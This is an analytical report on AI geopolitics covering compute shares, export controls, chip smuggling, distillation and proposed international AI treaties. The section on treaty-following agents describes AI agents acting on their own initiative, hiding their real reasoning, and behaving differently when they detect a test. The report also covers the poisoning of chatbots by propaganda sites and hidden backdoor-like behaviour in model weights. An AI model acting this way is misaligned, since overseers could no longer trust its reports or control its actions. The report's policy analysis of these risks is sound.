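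Those newer standards are for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to adopt them faster. Eight technology companies backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The timing confused even experts, because two days earlier Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum methods.

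British officials confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but they would not name the algorithms and said the NSA should answer questions about who had made the discovery. The NCSC urged organisations to act but kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The European Commission said the day after the American warning that it shared the concern. Claessens (2026) reported in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that German authorities had not ruled out shortening their own deadlines. It is unclear whether Washington had privately briefed the Commission or the German authorities.

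There is a good case for handling a discovery like this nationally at first. Each additional government that knows the details could leak them, and an attacker could use them before anyone had replaced the weak systems. The United States also had the technical staff to judge the findings. Other countries could adopt the existing remedy, post-quantum encryption, without knowing what was wrong, and about 70% of British internet traffic already used it. A treaty body that had to consult all its members might have been slower and less secure.

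But other countries had to trust the NSA, which protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit if they fixed their systems late. There is no public evidence that it delayed a warning for that reason, though an outside government could hardly check. Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of their own security.

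Washington may also have tried to stop the research. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause it, partly for fear that China would steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions. The NSA disputes the reports of a requested pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). An American pause would in any case bind only American companies. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

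The next discovery could come from a Chinese laboratory. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws in them to a government ministry within two days. A weakness in the underlying mathematics may fall outside that rule, but the laboratory would probably still tell the Chinese government first, as the American companies told the US government. Neither government is legally required to warn the other.

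## Measurements of how separate the American, Chinese and European ecosystems are

A Chinese laboratory's chance of making the next such discovery depends partly on its computing power. Estimates of American computing power range from five to ten times China's, mainly because researchers count different things.

### Chips and data centres

American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of all AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. Huawei plans much better chips, but its output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

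Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records cover much of the trade. Epoch AI combines those records with estimates of China's own production to work out where the chips go. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, as 何映辰 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*. The average chip in China is therefore little more than half as powerful as the world average. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power rose to 78%.

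*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted clusters, which are groups of chips working together. Epoch AI looked at the companies that own the chips, covering Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

| What researchers counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by the country where chips end up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of known clusters | To early 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
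| Computing power by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Not comparable |

The cluster count probably misses more in China than in the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its infrastructure.

A country's count can also differ greatly depending on whether activities are counted by location or by owner. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements. Swiss companies hold positions in nine of them, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold a position in one element, while Vietnam hosts activity in four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither location nor ownership is enough to give a government control.

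As a rough check, China's official data put its AI computing power at 788 exaflops in June 2025, and the market researcher IDC expected 1,037 by the end of that year (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). One exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so IDC's figure equals about a million Nvidia H100s, a leading chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 1.2 million for chips that China made or imported legally, and nearly 2 million with smuggled chips included. IDC's figure is close to the lower of these, though perhaps by luck. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 197,789 legal purchases of one older Nvidia chip, but lists this among its least certain figures.

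The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), the bank MUFG's summary of other estimates. Europe has ASML, which makes chip-making machines, but a European developer training a frontier model will almost certainly use American-designed chips, and often an American cloud company.

The largest data centres are even more concentrated. China had three of the top 60 in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

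### Models, money and users

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months and has roughly seven times as much computing power. This lead is the time a Chinese model needs to match an earlier American one. It depends on which abilities people test, and it can't include models that companies haven't released.

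The lag may be this short because Chinese engineers use their chips more efficiently, or because copying a result usually takes fewer resources than achieving it first. Chinese developers may also have access to much more American technology than counts of chips in China suggest.

American companies have far more money to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. That comparison understates Chinese spending because it leaves out state funds.

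The ecosystems are most separate in their users. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, where people use domestic chatbots instead. China's internet registry estimated from surveys that 515 million people in the country used generative AI in June 2025. Europeans, by contrast, mostly use the same American services as Americans, though with the delayed launches and missing features described earlier.

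### What Washington and Beijing restrict

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It now licenses sales of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, but nothing better, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Applicants must certify that the sale won't reduce the chip supply for American customers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. This condition serves an industrial aim as well as a security one.

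Beijing also holds back chip imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" as China builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind.

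The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, extends the controls to rented chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials decide each case separately. The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as ones that suggest products in online shops.

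Morrison Foerster explains that "large" means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. With the same assumptions as for the 20,000-chip cluster earlier, 760 chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre.

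It applies to each data centre, or to a group linked closely enough to work as one. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would work well for running many copies of a finished model but would be awkward for training one large model.

The rule also applies if a customer's ownership changes later. If a Chinese company bought Heron's Canadian developer, the operator of the Malaysian data centre would need a licence to keep serving the developer above the limit, even though no chips had moved. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence.

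Separately, exporters need licences to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them, so the operator of Heron's data centre would avoid this requirement but a Malaysian competitor would not. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia may therefore lose access to chips if it doesn't help enforce an American law, whatever its own AI law says.

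### Smuggled chips

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they start from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, it put the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power.

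CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolates from known cases to a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. These estimates are compatible but not independent, since they probably draw on many of the same indictments and news reports.

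China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At $50,000 a chip, the price one smuggler reportedly charged, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 64,000 H100s, about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate. But such a gap can also arise without smuggling. If a Malaysian server travels through Hong Kong, for instance, Malaysia may record Hong Kong as the destination while China records Malaysia as the origin.

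Singapore police arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, CNAS reports. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

An export check can't easily stop this trade because the first shipment may look lawful. A Malaysian buyer might order servers for a Malaysian data centre, for example, and the crime happens when somebody sends them on, across a border with no American officers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace three likely routes: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a chip importer, already under American scrutiny, that handled $4.6 billion of business. Kondi blames both weak enforcement and poor coordination between jurisdictions.

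### Rented chips

Estimates of rented computing are far less certain. Customs records don't capture rentals because only data crosses the border, and cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud companies own, accounts for what American laboratories rent, and estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million.

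The lower figure would add about a third to the computing power inside China, and the upper figure would multiply it more than fivefold. A claim that the United States has seven times as much computing power as China may therefore be right about where the chips are but badly wrong about who uses them. The November rule should narrow this uncertainty if data centres apply for licences, since each application must identify a customer.

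### Model outputs and open weights

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without obtaining its weights, by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach. A user in Shanghai can appear to be in Singapore, and because each answer is ordinary text, only the provider is in a position to see the pattern.

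American companies download Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

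A ban on importing Chinese AI models would be nearly impossible to enforce, because customs officers can't stop downloads. A condition in federal contracts against using the models could work better, since the government can refuse to pay a supplier that breaks it. How much risk the models pose is disputable. A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending any data to China, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code in certain situations.

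These two flows can form a loop. If a Chinese developer trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes that model, an American start-up may use abilities that came from Claude without Anthropic's safeguards and without paying Anthropic.

### The "AI Triad" study

In *The AI Triad*, Lin, Hua and Ying (2026) argue that the United States, China and the EU are building three diverging technological ecosystems. They combined policy analysis with technical benchmarks and industry data. They say a few private companies drive the American ecosystem, rapid use of AI across industry and government drives the Chinese one, and regulation drives the European one. They report differences in how models are built, rules on data, the movement of skilled workers and the interfaces through which programs connect.

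The publicity for the study made stronger claims than the study itself. The strongest is the title of a ScienceBlog article, *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge*. Lin and colleagues say only that the three paths "could become increasingly incompatible over time". Different national policies are evidence of divergence, but incompatibility is a technical claim. To test it, researchers would have to move models between ecosystems and measure what breaks or what the move costs.

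Current practice suggests that combining technology from different ecosystems is often easy. Airbnb can run a Chinese model on American machines, and Chinese developers train on American chips. CNAS found that, by 2025, only two of the models developed exclusively in China had used Chinese chips for training. DeepSeek designed its interface to accept software written for OpenAI's. Developers can also use distillation to train a model on the outputs of one built in another country.

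The evidence of a split is stronger for chips. Programs written for Nvidia's chips need changes before they run well on Huawei's, and Chinese developers will have more reason to make those changes as Huawei's production grows. Europe has its own laws, but it is hardly a separate ecosystem, because the chips, cloud services and models that Europeans use are mostly American. The data therefore suggest that there are three separate governance regimes but only two partly separate ecosystems, with a good deal of exchange between them.

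Lin and colleagues recommend common minimum standards for high-stakes uses, more joint safety research and controlled channels for scientific exchange. All three are easier while engineers in different countries still use similar tools, because a safety test written for an American model will usually work on a Chinese one.

### Leverage and suspicion

Because chips are scarce, the United States can use them to bargain. Chips also make it easier to see what others are building, because most pass through Taiwan and leave customs records. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down for a few months without losing its real advantage, which is nine times as much computing power.

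Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept competing. The five large American owners hold 71% of the world's computing power, or about 14% each on average. If China combined its entire 10%, it would have almost as much for a single project as the average company among those five. China would first have to connect many kinds of chips in many places, which would be slow and wasteful.

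*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues for a wider coalition and says that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. American officials justify the controls by pointing to what China might do with the chips. The November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used for cyberattacks, and said that the United States wants to reduce risk rather than cut economic ties.

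Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University gives a Chinese account in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Xiao accepts that AI matters for military power and that neither country wants to fall behind. But in Xiao's view, Washington increasingly treats every advance as part of a contest, which makes cooperation on safety politically difficult just when both countries need it. Xiao says Beijing is open to such cooperation, and that neither country can manage AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological misuse alone.

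Both accounts have some support. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips show that Chinese buyers want what the controls deny them, and an army could use that computing power. But when officials defend an American lead as a safety measure, they also give Beijing a reason to see the next safety proposal as a way to preserve that lead. China would then refuse even a deal that made both countries safer, out of concern that the United States would gain more from it.

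The controls also give China a motive to build a supply chain that nobody abroad can cut. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply disruptions. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests Beijing will give up some computing power now to reduce that exposure. Offering China better chips might therefore win less cooperation than it would have in 2022. If the Chinese effort succeeds, the United States will lose some leverage and foreign observers will lose the customs records. Huawei's low output suggests this is years away, but a treaty that depends on counting chips would be easier to set up before then.

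The terms of an agreement could reduce the suspicion or confirm it. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve an American advantage of about seven to one, and a term of this kind made the Baruch Plan unacceptable to Moscow. A common limit on the size of a training run would constrain American developers more, because they have more of the chips needed to exceed it. Kettemann (2026), in *Global AI governance essential in a divided world*, an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, suggests that countries keep control of critical infrastructure while sharing safety research and rules for frontier models. Xiao's proposals are more modest, such as channels for reporting major incidents and joint discussions of safety testing, and would not require either government to give up any chips.

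## Proposals for an international AI treaty, 2018 to 2026

Xiao's modest channels for cooperation are among the latest of many proposals from outside government. In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith called for an international AI organisation in which governments and experts would discuss problems and set common standards. Their examples included self-driving cars, personalised political advertising and autonomous weapons. Proposals for inspectors and limits on training became prominent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

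### Inspectors and computing limits

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the authority to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's forum would not have had that authority. "An IAEA for AI" soon became a common slogan.

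Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, gave reasons not to copy the IAEA too closely. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would mainly check the leaders in AI. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, which is slow and political. An international inspector who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety would probably learn how to build its models.

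Campaigners meanwhile began to draft treaties with numerical thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by the campaign group PauseAI and by Trager's team. Each would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The last column shows how quickly the 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach each threshold.

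| Proposal | Limit in operations | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 2 minutes |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 3.5 hours |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 35 hours |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 14 days |

The limits differ by up to a factor of 10,000, and only PauseAI's is as high as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Some drafts also have a higher tier. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models with more than 10²³ operations, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would let only a similar laboratory train models with more than 10²⁴.

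José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas proposed a framework convention in 2024 because they feared that separate treaties on separate AI problems would fragment the law. States would first agree on broad aims and create an institution, then add binding details in later agreements called protocols, as under the UN climate convention. Villalobos and Maas recognised that such a treaty might be too vague, so they advised listing the protocols at the start, with deadlines for negotiating them. Another group, led by Duncan Cass-Beggs, listed nine protocols.

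A framework lets states sign before they agree on the hard parts, but agreeing on those can take years. The climate convention took effect in 1994, and its first protocol with binding emission targets, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005. AI develops too fast for a delay that long.

### Jurisdictional certification

Trager and colleagues looked for a way to give international rules some force without sending foreign inspectors into companies. In their scheme, an International AI Organization would certify whole countries. Applied to Heron, it would work as follows:

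1. Canada passes a law that requires three licences: one for any model above a limit such as 10²⁴ operations, one for companies that train such models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre may not serve an unlicensed developer.
2. The international body checks whether Canada's law meets agreed minimum standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies Canada. It never has to examine Heron itself.
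3. Other members admit an AI product only if every country in its supply chain has a certificate. Malaysia, where Heron's training took place, therefore needs one too.
4. Members also refuse to export AI chips to countries without a certificate.
5. In a stronger version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate.

The last step deals with a common weakness of treaties, which is that each government hopes another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. If every member's law already requires the punishment, it happens unless governments act to stop it. But if a few large markets left the treaty, the remaining members might drop the requirement rather than lose trade with them.

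Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties enforced through trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that the threat of exclusion can change laws, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering, which they acknowledge is hard to measure.

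The scheme falls between national and international control. Canada keeps its own regulator, which can set rules stricter than the minimum and doesn't have to share Heron's secrets. A country with few specialists can ask the international body to monitor companies for it, but its own courts still impose the penalties. However, two of the proposal's authors worked at Microsoft, and a design that keeps international inspectors away from leading developers suits such a company.

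The scheme's sanctions would work best on countries that would lose more than its members if they were shut out of the market. Members could do without Malaysian data centres, but most of the world's computing power is in the United States, and few governments would cut their own companies off from American AI. The scheme would therefore put much less pressure on the United States than on Malaysia, unless the United States had already joined.

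Customs officers would also struggle to recognise banned goods. The import ban covers goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, but a car looks the same whichever AI model helped to design it. If China had no certificate, the many American companies that use downloaded Chinese models would have to prove that those models had not contributed to their exports.

Certification also leaves out military AI, for which Trager and colleagues expected slower progress. That gap would be hard to close through national law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that the rules for those fields are frequently unpublished. An auditor could therefore certify a country's civilian regulator without learning about its military projects, which could be its most dangerous.

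A certificate would show that Canada can supervise its developers, but it would not prove that Heron is safe, because even a good regulator can miss something, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. This matters most for an open-weight model that can help someone make a pathogen, because one certified regulator's mistake would put everyone at risk.

### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would cover military and civilian models and include both the United States and China. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would jointly set a compute threshold. They would test models above it at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

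Accredited private auditors would check how a developer manages risk and protects its model weights. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one uses. The drafts by Bilge and by Miotti and Wasil make an exception for an international laboratory, but this treaty does not.

The pause depends on someone being able to recognise an unacceptable risk. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the proposal discusses, says that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests stronger tests, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps untrained people.

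Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to prove that the model is safe, though they accept that this is not yet fully possible. Scholefield and colleagues take a similar approach. The institutes they propose must be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but they don't say how low it must be. By comparison, American nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years.

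Testing by national institutes would also create a conflict of interest. A Chinese institute would probably have to test Chinese models and an American one American models, because neither government would give the other's staff full access. Each institute would then have to accept the other's results, knowing that a strict verdict would hurt the tester's own country. Joint inspections by an international body, which the proposal recommends considering, would reduce this problem but bring back the worry about secrets.

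### A ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, wants to prevent its development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can measure that ability in advance, so the draft's rules concern computing power instead.

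Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. They would have to report smaller runs, down to 10²², to a new international agency, which could forbid those runs. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared facility within 120 days.

The 16-chip figure fits the training limits. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a single cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to break the main rule in any useful time. But it would reach the reporting threshold in 18 days. Cheaters could also link many small clusters, which is one reason the draft bans research on training models across scattered chips.

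The research ban is much broader, covering better training methods, AI based on new principles, and faster AI chips. Without it, a better method might let a permitted training run produce a forbidden ability. The agency could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits. It builds on Scher and colleagues' work, another draft agreement from 2025 that also combines chip controls with research restrictions.

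| | Trigger | Duties | Inspection | Non-members | Enforcement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | A limit such as 10²⁴ operations, or about 1,000 chips | License models, developers and data centres | International body audits national regulators, and companies on request | Members may refuse their AI products and withhold chips | Loss of certificate and market access | No set procedure; a state that leaves loses its privileges |
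| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Threshold set by AI safety institutes | Audit models and developers; pause if the risk is unacceptable | Institutes test models; visits to sites and tracking of chips | Trade and shared benefits as reasons to join | Each state enforces the rules at home | No clause |
| Superintelligence ban (*If Anyone Builds It*) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for existing models | Stop such training; declare large clusters; restrict research | Constant checks at declared sites; access to suspected sites within 24 hours | Almost no AI chips or chip-making machines; possible attack | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, force as a last resort | 12 months' notice, with large clusters removed or disabled |

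### Leaving the treaty

Exit terms matter because a state could use its membership to catch up and then leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent. START was to last 15 years, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. MIRI's draft borrows this wording but has no end date and requires 12 months' notice.

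The longer notice would help only if the other members could act on it. In Gan's model, a follower that has spent two years accumulating chips during a pause needs less than six months to catch the leader. Such a state could obey the treaty throughout its year of notice and overtake the leader soon afterwards. The draft therefore also requires a withdrawing state to give up its large clusters and chip-making machines. But a state that leaves to build superintelligence is the least likely to hand them over, so this clause depends on the threat of force.

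A fixed end date could make a pause easier to accept. In November 2026 Gan analysed "Plan A", under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI progress at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and safety research would continue. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as the one in Gan's main example, so the plan would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

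### Objections and answers

An agency with the power to stop AI development could favour its most powerful members or protect existing companies. To reduce this risk, Trager and colleagues would leave enforcement to states and give board seats to civil society and countries without frontier developers. Scholefield and colleagues would let each government make the final decision on whether to enforce a pause.

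The agency in MIRI's draft treaty would have much more power. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, none with a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to tighten the training limit for everyone. The draft protects confidential information and lets states contest decisions, but appeals go mostly to the same council. A two-thirds vote can also permit larger training runs for uses such as medicine, so as few as six or seven governments would control a valuable permission that they could trade.

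The conditional treaty would give up few of AI's benefits if most models pass their tests, because certification lets any model that meets the minimum standards go ahead. The ban would give up far more. People could keep using existing models at monitored sites, but developers could not train successors to the largest ones without a special exemption. MIRI argues that no benefit is worth human extinction. This is a good argument for someone who thinks extinction is likely, but it won't persuade a government that puts the chance near zero.

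*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the book argues much more fully for the danger than for a treaty as the best remedy, or for adopting one now. MIRI does address the timing in the draft, where it considers the situation already out of hand and doubts that the evidence will become much clearer before it is too late. That is a reason to act early under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that this treaty would work better than a milder one that more states would sign.

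A treaty could burden poorer countries more than rich ones, which already have the regulators, chips and models that the rules would be written around. Trager and colleagues propose offering poorer countries monitoring as a service, help with building a regulator, and access to safe AI. Scholefield and colleagues also favour sharing AI's benefits. MIRI's draft treaty would set membership fees on a scale like the UN's, with voluntary contributions for training and safety research. But it would also restrict sales of chip-making machines even between members, partly because the buyer might later leave the treaty, and this could make it very hard for a country with no chip industry to start one.

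The proposals differ in how they would keep non-members from racing ahead. Trager and colleagues rely on restricting trade with non-members and withholding chips from them. Scholefield and colleagues require the two leading states to join, which would remove much of the problem but assumes that the hardest negotiation has succeeded. MIRI's draft allows members to sabotage or bomb AI facilities in any country, member or not, after other measures have failed or in an emergency.

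This last answer turns the sabotage threat from *Superintelligence Strategy* into a shared rule. Only members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a state that never signed could be attacked for training a commercial model. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter's wording refers to armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one. The threat might not be credible against a nuclear power.

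### Coalitions of middle powers

If the United States and China won't negotiate, other countries could start without them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might set up the certification scheme and admit others later. Allies could share information more easily and agree faster, but outsiders would have less reason to see the rules as legitimate.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, proposes a coalition of middle powers, countries with some wealth and influence but no realistic chance of winning an AI race. It argues that these countries would lose whether the race ended in disaster or in a superpower's victory. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders. If a superpower continued dangerous research, they would jointly impose sanctions, then isolate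 it economically. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence.

A coalition of middle powers could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips if the Netherlands and Taiwan both joined. But these two governments would be among the members with the most to lose from cutting off that supply. Taiwan depends on American support for its security, and Washington could cut members off from American models and cloud services, which most of them use every day.

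Middle powers could more realistically start by acting as customers. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, mentions that they could open their markets only to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that meet certain standards. A company might skip one small market, as some have delayed products in Europe, but it would be more reluctant to lose Canada, Japan, Brazil and the EU together. Such standards could improve the products these countries buy, but would do little about a model that a superpower keeps for its own use.

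### Agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* also proposes a different way to make promises credible. States would build their agents to follow instructions except where an action would breach a particular treaty. Suppose Canada and Portugal agree not to attack each other's hospitals, and a Canadian official tells an agent to disable a network in Lisbon. The agent would go through these steps:

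1. It looks for treaty clauses that the order might breach, and finds the one on hospitals.
2. It considers what the clause could mean and whether the network belongs to a hospital, checking earlier rulings if the text is unclear.
3. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach.
4. If the risk is above a level that the treaty allows, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

An ordinary AI agent might carry out the attack if told to, or even unasked if it judged that Canada would benefit. Portugal could not tell whether anyone had ordered the attack. If Canada could prove that its agents refuse such acts, Portugal would need to inspect less of what Canada does with them. The same method might also hold a leading country to a promise to share AI's benefits after it had become too powerful for others to punish.

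The proof is the difficult part, because an agent's written reasoning may not be how it reached its decision. In experiments the article describes, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about international custom. The models described the correct legal method, but further questions revealed that they had not used it. A model can also behave well when it detects a test, then behave differently afterwards. The two governments could test agents together until both were satisfied, but they would still need to know that the agent in use was the one they had tested.

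Two agents can read the same clause differently, just as lawyers for two countries can. Each government would prefer an agent that favors its interpretation in doubtful cases, so both sides could claim to comply while doing things the other considered violations. The article suggests a tribunal to settle such disputes, and treaties much longer and more detailed than people could easily use.

Someone could also try to corrupt what the agents read. The article cites the Pravda network, a group of websites that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian items a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A similar campaign could fabricate evidence of how governments had applied a treaty. Agents would be safer if they consulted only records that all members had authenticated, but someone would then have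 to control the archive of those records.

Another gap is that the proposal deals mainly with agents that governments use. A ministry could give a task the treaty forbids to a contractor, or to an older agent without the restriction. Members could extend the duty to private agents through national law, but they would then need to enforce it on every company and downloaded model. Treaty-following agents could support an agreement on cyberattacks or military conduct, but they could not replace limits on training, because a state that can train a powerful agent can also train one that ignores the treaty.

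## What governments have agreed about AI, and what they have refused

Researchers and campaigners wrote the drafts that provide for inspectors and training limits. Governments have signed texts with much weaker commitments, and most of those texts are not legally binding.

### A treaty with large exemptions

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. Eleven countries from outside the Council helped to negotiate it, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Those three have signed it, as have Britain and the EU. China took no part. The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. No signatory ratified it in the first year.

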